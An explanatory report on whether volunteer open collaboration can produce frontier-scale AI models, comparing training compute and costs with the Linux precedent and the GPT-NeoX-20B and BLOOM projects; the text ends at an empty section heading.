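# Whether volunteer open collaboration can produce frontier-scale AI models

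## What volunteer collaboration and frontier scale mean

The largest artificial intelligence models come from a few companies, which employ the engineers, own or rent the computers and decide how much of the result to share. Linux, a free-software operating system that now runs a large part of the world's servers, began in 1991 as a collaboration over the internet among programmers who mostly had never met, many of them unpaid. Volunteer open collaboration on AI is an attempt to do something similar, in which people who are not employed for the purpose pool their work, data and computers in the open to train a model together. Researchers and start-ups have tried versions of this since about 2020, but it is not yet clear whether any version can produce a frontier-scale model. A frontier-scale model is one whose training takes about as much computing as that of the largest models of its time.

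### Four meanings of "open"

People who call a model "open" or "community-built" may mean any of four things, and a project can have one without the others.

People who call a project a volunteer effort may mean that the work was unpaid. A volunteer contributes work or computing power without pay, whether by writing code, cleaning text or testing the result. Scholars use the term "peer production" when many people choose their own tasks and share what they make, without a firm or prices directing them. Some contributors to open projects are not volunteers, such as engineers whose employers pay them to improve public code.

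"Volunteer collaboration" may mean that people donated the computing. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, runs on machines lent by ordinary people, who don't need to know anything about proteins. In other projects, researchers volunteer their time but may train their models on a taxpayer-funded supercomputer.

A training run has open entry, or is permissionless, if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without individual approval. This definition doesn't depend on payment, and some permissionless networks pay their participants. An organisation, called the operator, usually still designs, starts and monitors the run. Each participant supplies a node, which is a machine or a group of machines.

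Finally, a model can be released openly without being built collaboratively. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, and it is fully open if the training data and training code are public too. A company can have salaried staff train a model privately on its own chips and then publish the weights, which benefits the public but involves no open collaboration.

Arguments about open AI often conflate open weights, permissionless training and volunteer collaboration. A powerful model with open weights is evidence that powerful models can be free to download, but not that volunteers can make one. A permissionless run on rented data-centre chips is evidence that strangers' machines can train a model together, but it doesn't establish whether anyone would supply enough machines for free. It is therefore useful to ask of any case who did the work, who owned the machines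 and who paid.

### How training works

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The weights start out random, so the model's first outputs are noise. Training software feeds the model a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. The software measures the error in these predictions, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. These values make up the gradient. The software uses them to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch.

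DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was updated about 235,000 times during training, each time on a batch of about 63 million tokens. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the scale of AI training, gives these figures in its article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Training a frontier model on one chip would take far too long, so thousands of chips split each batch between them. Each chip computes the gradient for its share, and the average of these gradients is the gradient for the whole batch. The chips have to exchange results before any of them can take the next step. If a chip updated its weights using only its own gradient, they would soon differ from the weights on the other chips, and the other chips' gradients would no longer fit its copy of the model.

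Inside a data centre, very fast links between the chips make this exchange tolerable, but home internet connections are much slower. Epoch AI calculated that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to roughly 600 million parameters, about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

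The arrangement just described is data parallelism, in which every node holds the whole model, trains on different data and exchanges updates. When connections are slow, each node usually trains alone, perhaps for hundreds of steps, and then shares the difference between its weights before and after, called a pseudo-gradient. This greatly reduces traffic, but it is not mathematically the same as ordinary training, and the resulting model can be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. Every node also still needs enough memory for the entire model, which excludes most home computers once the model is large.

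Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers across nodes, so small machines can help train a model that none of them could hold in memory. Each node runs its own layers and passes the results to the next node, and the corrections travel back along the same chain. Neighbouring nodes must communicate constantly, and a node that drops out interrupts the chain. Nodes spend relatively less time waiting for the network when the model is large, because the computation inside a layer grows with the square of its width while the traffic grows only in proportion to the width.

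These methods mostly serve pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A pretrained model can continue a paragraph but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Developers used to treat post-training as a modest addition, but that has changed. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The change is fairly convenient for pooled training, because separate machines can produce the attempts with little communication, even using a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date.

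### Counting the computing

The standard measure of a training run's scale is the number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers, that it takes in total. For pretraining there is a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of FLOP used per weight for each token in training. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which count as two FLOP under the convention that Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* sets out for Epoch AI's database. Computing the gradient in the backward pass takes twice as many, which adds four.

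In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Many recent models use only part of their weights on any one token, and for those the rule should count only the weights in use. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts takes additional computing. But it shows why a parameter count, the number usually given in headlines, is a poor guide to scale. Developers get the most from a given amount of computing by enlarging the model and the training text in proportion, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling. A model eight times larger then needs eight times the text, and so 64 times the computing.

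### The size and price of a frontier run

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the best-documented reference point for the top of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run. That is more than 8,000 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power (an "H100-equivalent"). That is about 28,000 years on one H100, or about 100 days on a hundred thousand of them. The run would use 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million at rental prices of around $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate per FLOP, a run of INTELLECT-1's size would cost about $59,000, which a small research group could raise from a few sponsors, unlike the sum for Grok 4.

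Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. Our World in Data explains that Epoch's database grades estimates by how far off they may plausibly be: a factor of 3 when the developer has given technical details, 10 when the inputs are less certain, and 31 for a best guess. The Grok 4 figure is useful for comparing runs that differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but not for ranking runs of similar size.

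Grok 4 has also probably lost the record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, and each is much faster than an H100. Calculating a FLOP total from the number of chips also requires the length of the run and the share of their peak speed that the chips reached. Companies know their totals but don't publish them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a crude outside estimate.

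The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is best treated as a fixed benchmark that is probably below the current frontier. This makes the comparison lenient to volunteers, because a project that falls far short of Grok 4 falls even further short of what the leading companies are training now. Epoch AI's figure also covers only the final training run and excludes the experiments leading up to it, which require additional computing.

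### A frontier that moves

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The growth is uneven, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 because it had found more efficient gains in post-training. If the average rate had held from Grok 4's release to December 2026, the largest training run would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as Grok 4's. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

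Reaching today's frontier is a different goal for volunteers from keeping up with the frontier. To reach today's frontier, a project has to gather 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP once, at any date. To keep up, it has to gather that much now and then increase the amount fivefold every year. If a project matches Grok 4's training compute three years late and the trend continues, the largest training run at that time will use 125 times as much compute, so the project will still be far behind the frontier.

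Record-setting training runs quickly become ordinary. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month. Around the same time, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the largest data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million.

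Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than the growth in computing, and better chips account for most of the difference, since a dollar buys roughly 49% more performance each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows a slower rise in costs, using Epoch's database. The most expensive run on record costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did. The two may differ because the chart covers only models with a cost estimate, and the newest ones mostly have none. Keeping up also costs far more than any one run. Anthropic's company-wide spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

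A project with few machines can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better equipment. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months, so a group with a hundredth of a company's computers has to find more of them rather than train for a hundred times as long. Pooled training has been growing faster than the frontier, but from a tiny base, and Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up this decade.

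A smaller model can still be useful. FLOP measure the scale of training, and better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP every year. A volunteer project's models can therefore keep improving even as the project falls steadily further behind the frontier.

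## Linux: how volunteers built an operating system and who came to pay

Linux is the usual precedent for building AI with volunteers. Its programmers, few of whom were paid for the work at first, built an operating system good enough to compete with Microsoft's. Companies now pay for most of the work. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on why the volunteers succeeded and how the companies' money changed the project.

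### From one student's project to a hierarchy of maintainers

Linus Torvalds began writing Linux in 1991 as a 21-year-old student. He wanted to build a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and divides the processor and memory among programs. Lerner and Tirole (2002) recount in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that he started from Minix, an existing system for personal computers, and that after about six months a friend let him post his own version on a university server. This version was minimal, with a few tens of thousands of lines of code. Torvalds told readers of online bulletin boards that the system needed creative programming before it would be fully usable. Linux had about a hundred users after a year and half a million by 1994.

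Programmers had released free software before Linux, notably in the GNU project, which supplied many of the other components of a complete Linux system. But Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, argues that nobody before Torvalds really understood how to run an open project, because the people leading the GNU tools were isolated and generally unwelcoming. Torvalds accepted code from strangers, and as more of it arrived he wrote less himself, spent his time reviewing it, and gradually left most decisions to a group of lieutenants.

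The developers still work this way. Each part of the kernel, such as networking or sound, has a maintainer. A programmer who wants to change a part sends its maintainer a patch listing the lines to add and remove. Other developers may test or review it. A maintainer who accepts the patch signs it and passes it up towards Torvalds, who releases a new version every nine or ten weeks. Torvalds has the final say over what goes in, but he can't order anyone to write anything. Lerner and Tirole call this real authority without formal authority. Programmers follow a leader's recommendations as long as they trust that his aims match theirs. If they stop trusting him, they can copy the code and start a rival version.

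Torvalds at first prohibited anyone from charging for Linux, then relaxed the terms after half a year. Linux uses the General Public License (GPL), which came from the Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind GNU. Anyone may copy, change and sell the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must release its source code on the same terms. A company can therefore build a business on Linux, but it can't sell an improved version and keep its source code secret.

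### When self-selection beats a firm

Economists had no ready explanation for a project like this. Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that people organise work through markets when buying and selling is cheap, and through firms when it is cheaper to have a manager give instructions. Most free-software programmers were following neither prices nor orders. The legal scholar Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, proposed that they were using a third method, peer production, which under certain conditions costs less than either. (The penguin is the Linux mascot.)

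Benkler's argument begins with how people in a joint project work out what to do. They follow prices in a market and a manager's instructions in a firm. But to set a price or give a sensible instruction, someone must first describe the worker, the task and the likely result, and for creative work that description is always crude. Law firms, for instance, pay new graduates nearly identical salaries although the graduates differ widely in ability and motivation. Workers know much more about what they are good at and what they feel like doing this month. If they choose their own tasks, the project benefits from that knowledge, provided it can filter out people who overrate themselves.

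A firm also restricts who can work on what, since its employees mostly work with each other and on things the firm owns. Suppose two firms each have five programmers and five problems. If each firm uses only its own programmers, there are 50 possible pairings of a programmer with a problem. Pooling the programmers and problems raises that to 100, and the best available match for each problem tends to improve. Benkler therefore expects increasing returns as more people, materials and projects enter the pool.

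Both advantages depend on differences between people. For a job such as pulling a lever all day, anyone with the minimum ability will do, so there is little to gain from letting people choose their tasks.

Volunteers also need a motive, but Benkler argues that even a weak one is enough if many people share the work. A project that takes thousands of hours is a heavy burden for a few dozen people, but 15,000 people would each have to give very little. On this view, even an enormously complex project can suit volunteers if it meets three conditions. It has to be modular, meaning that people can produce the parts independently and at different times. Most of the parts have to be small. Finally, it must take little effort to integrate the parts, which includes combining good contributions and keeping out bad ones.

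NASA's Clickworkers project met all these conditions. Tens of thousands of people marked craters on pictures of Mars, in sessions as short as five minutes, and software averaged their marks so that individual mistakes mattered little. Benkler thinks a novel is poorly suited to this kind of collaboration because chapters written by many people rarely form a coherent whole. Varying the size of the tasks also helps, because enthusiasts can take on more. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 3,149 open source projects in which three-quarters of the contributors had contributed only once, while the most active tenth had written 72% of the code.

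Linux's maintainers integrate the contributions. Benkler accepts this much hierarchy, as long as the people who assemble the product don't also own it. Otherwise contributors may feel they are working free for someone else's profit. He suggests this may be why volunteer moderators left the internet company AOL once they realised they were adding to its value. The GPL protects Linux developers against one form of this, because nobody can shut them out of the code they helped write.

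This argument assumes that many people already own the equipment they need. For more than 150 years, printing presses, film studios and broadcasting systems were so expensive that whoever could pay for them organised the production of information and culture. Cheap personal computers removed most of that cost and left human creativity as the main scarce input. Benkler expects peer production to do best under these conditions. He makes no claim about ordinary physical goods, citing cars and shoes as things that firms produce more efficiently, and does not expect peer production to replace firms or markets.

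### Why programmers worked unpaid

Benkler's theory requires only that people have some motive. Lerner and Tirole tried to identify the motives and doubted that altruism explained much, since many beneficiaries of free software were well-off individuals or Fortune 500 companies.

Often the programmers needed the software themselves. Lerner and Tirole studied four projects, and in three of them (the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the Sendmail email program) the founders were trying to solve problems from their day jobs. Torvalds started the fourth, Linux, mainly out of curiosity. A system administrator who fixes a bug in an open program can use the fixed program right away, even if nobody else ever contributes. The work can also be more fun than what an employer assigns. Students get to know open code at university, which makes it easier for them to contribute later,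 and people who answer other users' questions about Apache often learn something themselves.

Lerner and Tirole analyse reputation more closely than any other motive. Programmers may want the respect of their peers, a better job or access to investors, all of which require them to show talent. This incentive is strongest when the right people can see the work, effort makes a visible difference and the result reveals ability. Open source does well on all three, because anyone can look up who solved a problem, how hard it was and whether the solution was clever. This seems to have helped programmers' careers. IBM and other companies hired many Apache contributors, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all made their names in open source.

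The same reasoning suggests that volunteers will neglect jobs that do little to impress other programmers, such as writing manuals, designing simple interfaces and helping beginners. Red Hat, founded in 1995, built a business on filling this gap by selling technical support and versions of Linux that were easier to install.

### Who pays now

Other companies had different reasons to spend money on software they couldn't own. IBM sold servers that ran Linux, so improving Linux made them more attractive. Benkler adds that the investment freed IBM from relying on other firms' proprietary software. Chip makers such as Intel and AMD want the kernel to work well on their hardware, and the cheapest way to ensure this is often to have their own engineers write the code and send it to the maintainers.

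In 2007, people still commonly described the Linux kernel as the work of volunteers, according to LWN, a news site that follows kernel development. Its writers matched each change to the author's employer and found that most kernel developers were paid for the work. Comparable records go back only to 2005, so they miss the kernel's first fourteen years.

The number of developers has grown along with the funding. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* gives 389 for version 2.6.11 and 1,150 for version 2.6.30, about four years later. By 2016, some 14,000 developers from more than 1,300 companies had contributed since the records began, according to ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016). Both articles drew on reports that the Linux Foundation (2008) first published to show who writes and sponsors Linux. The Foundation is a non-profit that promotes Linux, gets much of its funding from member companies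 and employs some maintainers.

LWN still counts the changes in each release by employer. In its tables, "no employer" means the author worked unpaid, and "unknown" means LWN couldn't tell.

| Kernel version | No employer | Unknown | Intel, the largest employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 (July 2025) | 6.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| 7.0 (2026) | 4.2% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

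The unpaid share appears to have fallen sharply between 6.16 and 6.19, but some of the fall may come from how authors were classified, because the unknown group grew. Even if every unknown author were a volunteer, volunteers would have made only about 14% to 16% of the changes in each version. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) identifies 227 employers that supported work on that version, none of which came close to a majority.

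Volunteers play an even smaller part in deciding which patches go into the kernel. Benkler wrote in 2002 that volunteers integrated code into the kernel, and used this as evidence that integration didn't need much money. In version 6.19, maintainers with no employer gave 1.6% of the signatures that accept other people's patches, and those of unknown affiliation gave 3.1%. Maintainers at Meta gave 11.8% and those at Google 9.9%. Meta ranks much lower as a source of patches, so most of its influence comes from employing people who handle other developers' work.

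Linux still has some features of peer production. Strangers can still send patches, and 333 people contributed for the first time in release 6.19. Corbet found that 36% of the 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and 2022 appeared in only one release. The project can absorb that turnover because a patch remains useful after its author has left.

### A patch compared with a training step

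Training a single large model differs from writing a kernel in almost every respect that Benkler considered important, beginning with modularity. Hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips and their related code made up about a third of the changes in the first test version of Linux 7.3, released in August 2026. Developers working on file systems could ignore that code completely, and Torvalds remarked that the rest of the changes looked normal if you masked it out (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). A maintainer can also usually reverse a faulty patch and leave the others in place.

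A model in training doesn't divide into separate pieces the way Linux does. Machines can share the work within one step, but each step starts from the weights that all the previous steps produced and changes nearly all of them. By the end, no contributor can point to a part of the model as their own work. If a participant sends bad updates in the third week and the operator finds out in the fifth, the operator can't just subtract them, because the other machines have spent two weeks calculating gradients for the altered model. The clean remedy is to go back to a copy saved before the bad updates and repeat all the training since. Some researchers are trying to assemble models from parts that people train separately, which would make the work more modular.

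Small tasks are less of a problem, since lending a computer takes even less effort than marking craters. But the computer needs enough memory and a fast enough connection to be useful, however willing its owner is.

Self-selection, however, adds almost nothing to pretraining. Peer production works well when people know things about their own talents that a manager doesn't. In pretraining, software assigns each machine its data or its layers, the owner chooses nothing, and one H100 is about as good as another. The work resembles Benkler's lever-pulling job, with chips in place of workers. People who lend chips to a training run are supplying capital, which Benkler assumes is cheap. His theory fits better where people contribute judgement, for example by writing training code, choosing texts or finding a model's mistakes.

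The motives that Lerner and Tirole describe are also weaker for people who donate computing. Donating a thousand chip-hours reveals nothing about the donor's talent. It also doesn't solve an immediate problem for the donor the way a bug fix does, because the computing is worth little to them unless the whole run succeeds. If it succeeds and the weights are open, people who gave nothing can use the model just as freely. Linux has free-riders too, and they do it no harm, but its contributors have usually gained something from the work itself. Donors of computing may still care about the cause or enjoy taking part, but they would have to care more than someone who spends an evening working on a driver for their own laptop.

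Software can average thousands of model updates automatically, much as it averaged the marks on Mars, but checking them is harder. A maintainer can read a patch and see what it is meant to do, but nobody can tell from reading billions of tiny numerical changes whether they came from the assigned calculation. Clickworkers dealt with errors by having several people mark the same crater, which cost the project almost nothing, but having a second machine repeat every calculation in a training run would double the computing.

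Integrating changes has become harder even for Linux maintainers now that AI has made patches easier to write. More contributors do not help a project that is limited by how much its maintainers can review. About 5% of the changes in version 7.2 were tagged as AI-assisted, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The next version, 7.3, set records with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, of whom 807 were new. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who had accepted more patches in 6.19 than anyone else, estimated that between a third and a half of the networking patches for 7.3's main development branch were low-priority fixes and tidying that seemed to come from AI. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", although they were using several frontier models to help with reviews.

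The largest difference between developing Linux and training a frontier model is the equipment. A kernel developer needs a personal computer, which most already have for other reasons. If the 3,021 developers of Linux 7.3 had split the estimated $490 million bill for training Grok 4 equally, each would have owed about $162,000, enough to rent an H100 for nine years. By Benkler's reasoning, equipment this expensive makes training a frontier model look more like publishing with a printing press than writing software on a home computer.

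### Linux as a sponsored commons

A defender of the analogy can reply that Linux itself no longer passes this test for volunteers. Unpaid programmers started it, but salaried engineers brought it to its present size. The fair comparison may be with a sponsored commons, a shared resource that many organisations pay to maintain and none can take away from the others. An open frontier model would then need companies, governments or foundations with reasons to share the cost, rather than half a billion dollars' worth of donated chips.

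This reply is reasonable, and some of the reasons companies supported Linux would apply to AI. A firm whose products depend on a rival's model is in much the same position as IBM was with other companies' software. Sellers of chips or cloud computing gain when more people run AI, whoever made the model. Some companies already release the weights of models they trained alone, for similar reasons.

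Linux is easier to fund than a shared training run, though, because Intel can pay its own engineers to work on the parts of the kernel that matter to Intel without negotiating a budget with AMD. The sponsors of a training run can't each fund only the part that serves their own customers. They would have to agree in advance on the data, design, budget and leadership, and each would have to weigh the shared model against one it could train and keep for itself.

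Contributions to Linux also accumulate. Code from the 1990s can stay in the kernel for as long as it is useful, and each release adds to the last. A larger AI model is usually trained from random weights, so it can't reuse the computing done for its predecessor, and the amount needed at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year. The training code, cleaned data and experience do carry over, and volunteers or sponsors could build those up gradually. But a consortium would have to raise most of its money before anyone knew how good the model would be, whereas Red Hat was founded when Linux already worked and had half a million users.

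## GPT-NeoX and BLOOM: volunteer researchers on lent computers

The programmers who started Linux already owned the computers they needed, but people who wanted to build a large language model in the open had to borrow theirs. Two groups managed it in 2022. The volunteers of EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on a cloud company's chips, and a research workshop called BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Both wanted a public counterpart to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had announced in 2020 and let outsiders use only through its own service.

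### EleutherAI: from a chat server to a large model

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. Anyone could join and read almost every discussion, and nobody was paid. One founder, Connor Leahy, had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme, so the group started with those. EleutherAI recalled a year later that its members hadn't expected to get far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

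OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so the volunteers collected their own. The result, called the Pile, was 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. Some of the work was tedious, and a web developer who found the server through a Reddit post spent the next month scraping and processing data. But the job suited volunteers, since one person could clean court opinions while another worked on subtitles, and finished parts didn't have to be redone. According to *The Pile* (2021), models about the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, did better in many domains after training on it than after training on ordinary web text. The Pile was also available to other developers, and the makers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than any that EleutherAI built, used it.

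EleutherAI did not have enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. In January 2021, the day after releasing the Pile, it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. CoreWeave would supply the chips, and EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to make a version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. EleutherAI had planned to publish the weights anyway, and CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking what EleutherAI called Microsoft's monopoly. A global chip shortage then delayed the hardware for most of the year. While they waited, the volunteers used Google's chips to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

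The training run that followed used 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and lasted 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports 150,000 updates on about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens in total. With 20 billion parameters, the rule of six gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. (EleutherAI's own history gives 400 billion tokens, which would make it 4.8 × 10²².) GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens and took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. A run that size would have lasted some 14 months on CoreWeave's 96 chips, which may be why the volunteers settled for a smaller model.

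The paper lists seventeen authors and credits five of them with building the training software. The team hadn't set aside enough storage for the copies of the model saved during training, so they had to move the copies by hand, and more than once they forgot, which crashed the run. They also found a coding error that gave each layer two separate normalisation steps (which keep its numbers in a manageable range) instead of the one shared step in the design. By then the run was much too far along to restart, but small experiments later suggested that the error did no harm.

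GPT-NeoX-20B performed between the largest version of GPT-3 and the next size down. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3 and 69% for the smaller one. It fell much further behind the largest on trivia questions, scoring 26% against 41%. When EleutherAI released the weights in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. Its code and training data, the Pile, were also public.

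### A workshop of a thousand researchers

BigScience's organisers had a particular computer in mind from the start: Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris with almost 2,700 AI chips. In late 2020 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, began talking with managers at the two public bodies behind the machine. In February 2021 French researchers applied for 5 million hours of computing time, according to BigScience's *Short history*. They received a grant worth an estimated €3 million. Once more than 200 people had joined, the organisers turned the project into a year-long research workshop, which made it easy for outsiders to take part.

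More than 1,200 people registered for the project. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) could trace a direct contribution to the published results for 365 of them. They were volunteers in that the project could not pay them, but many worked as researchers in universities and companies, and some employers let them contribute. BigScience never became a legal entity. The organisers thought setting one up would take too long, and an informal project was easier for company researchers to join without asking several layers of management.

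Participants split into working groups, which grew in number from 10 to 30. Some groups chose the model's design or wrote tests for it. Others dealt with privacy law, carbon emissions, or the rights of people whose writing would be in the training data. A few moved away from the model and made their own datasets of biomedical or historical text.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) documents the model's training data, which was the largest joint product besides the model itself. ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Volunteers found 252 of its sources, many at hackathons that BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language. The volunteers' sources didn't provide enough text for a model of this size, so 38% of ROOTS came from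 an existing collection of web pages.

The choice of languages is probably the clearest example of peer production in either project. Participants began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and broadened the list on the advice of language communities. Any three fluent speakers could then add another if they promised to select its sources and guide the processing. This rule favours languages that people are willing to work on, which are not necessarily the ones with the most speakers. ROOTS has 485 gigabytes of English but no German, Japanese or Russian. It does include Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, with 170 kilobytes of text, about as much as a short book.

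### Training BLOOM

The engineers spent several months on a trial model with 104 billion parameters, and it failed. Their chips stored numbers in a 16-bit format that can't represent anything above about 65,000. Larger values overflowed, and the model's errors grew instead of shrinking. Newer A100 chips support another 16-bit format, which is less precise but has a much larger range. Olatunji Ruwase, an engineer from outside Hugging Face, wrote the software to use this format, and the final run went smoothly. One or two chips failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically.

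BLOOM's training run began on 11 March 2022. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it took about 1.08 million chip-hours and caused only 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing, with trial runs and testing causing the rest.

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Lender of the chips | CoreWeave | French state |
| Chips | 96 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Duration | 76 days | about 3.5 months |
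| Parameters | 20 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 472 billion | 366 billion |
| FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | 5.7 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²³ |

BLOOM therefore used slightly more compute than GPT-3 had two years earlier, but the frontier had moved by then. Google announced PaLM less than a month into BLOOM's training. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six and a half times as much as BLOOM.

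BLOOM also had too little text for its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published during the run, implied that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had two. GPT-NeoX-20B had roughly the right number by luck, because the volunteers had let it train for longer than planned after seeing it still improve. BLOOM's engineers added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which was all they could do at that stage. With hindsight, the same computing could have produced a better model with about 57 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, over three times the text in ROOTS. OpenAI had made the same misjudgement with GPT-3, so the mistake is little evidence of a weakness specific to volunteer projects.

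On HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford University, BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3 and worse than newer models. Le Scao and colleagues compared it most closely with OPT, Meta's model of the same size. On a set of English reasoning tests, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the prompt contained no worked example, and matched or beat it when the prompt contained one. Neither model did much better than chance on several of these tests. BLOOM was better than OPT at summarising text in a range of languages. Its translation results depended heavily on how much text the volunteers had found in each language. It scored 46 out of 100 from French to English on a measure of overlap with a human translation, but only about 1 between Swahili and Yoruba in either direction.

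### Who decided, and who did the engineering

BigScience tried to decide things by consensus, which was slow, and mostly in writing, so that people in every time zone could take part. Jean Zay was available only for a fixed period, so the data had to be ready by a certain date, and many tasks depended on others. Texts had to be chosen before they could be cleaned, and it was hard to choose them before agreeing on rules about privacy and copyright. The groups did much of this in parallel, with mixed success. When participants hadn't settled a question by the deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to it. Akiki and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much otherwise.

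Engineering relied on paid staff even more. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits more than half a dozen of the company's full-time employees with running the training from start to finish. Developers at Microsoft and Nvidia, which had written the underlying software, gave advice and fixed problems, and public employees looked after the supercomputer. Volunteers in the engineering group also helped, but the division of labour looks a lot like that of Linux today, where several organisations pay specialists to do the urgent work.

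Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model on an existing web dataset. The organisers involved more people partly to improve the data and to give those outside the big laboratories a say. So BigScience is good evidence that a thousand volunteers can improve what goes into a model, but not that they can make it bigger.

The participants also wrote BLOOM's licence, which lets anyone use the model free of charge but prohibits 13 kinds of use. EleutherAI attached no such conditions. Black and colleagues argued that companies and governments rich enough to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual. BigScience was also more cautious with its data. For legal and privacy reasons, it made only 223 of the 498 components of ROOTS directly available, so BLOOM has open weights but isn't fully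 open.

Nearly all the accounts of how BigScience worked come from people who took part. In a survey at the end of the project, participants praised its openness and asked for more steering and more funding. Only 24 people answered, and those who had lost interest were presumably the least likely to reply. The closest thing to outside criticism came from Phang and colleagues at EleutherAI, some of whose members also worked on BLOOM. They objected that BigScience held its discussions in a chat that only invited participants could read. They also acknowledged that EleutherAI's own volunteers, though enthusiastic at first, often delivered late or stopped contributing.

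### Why no successor kept up

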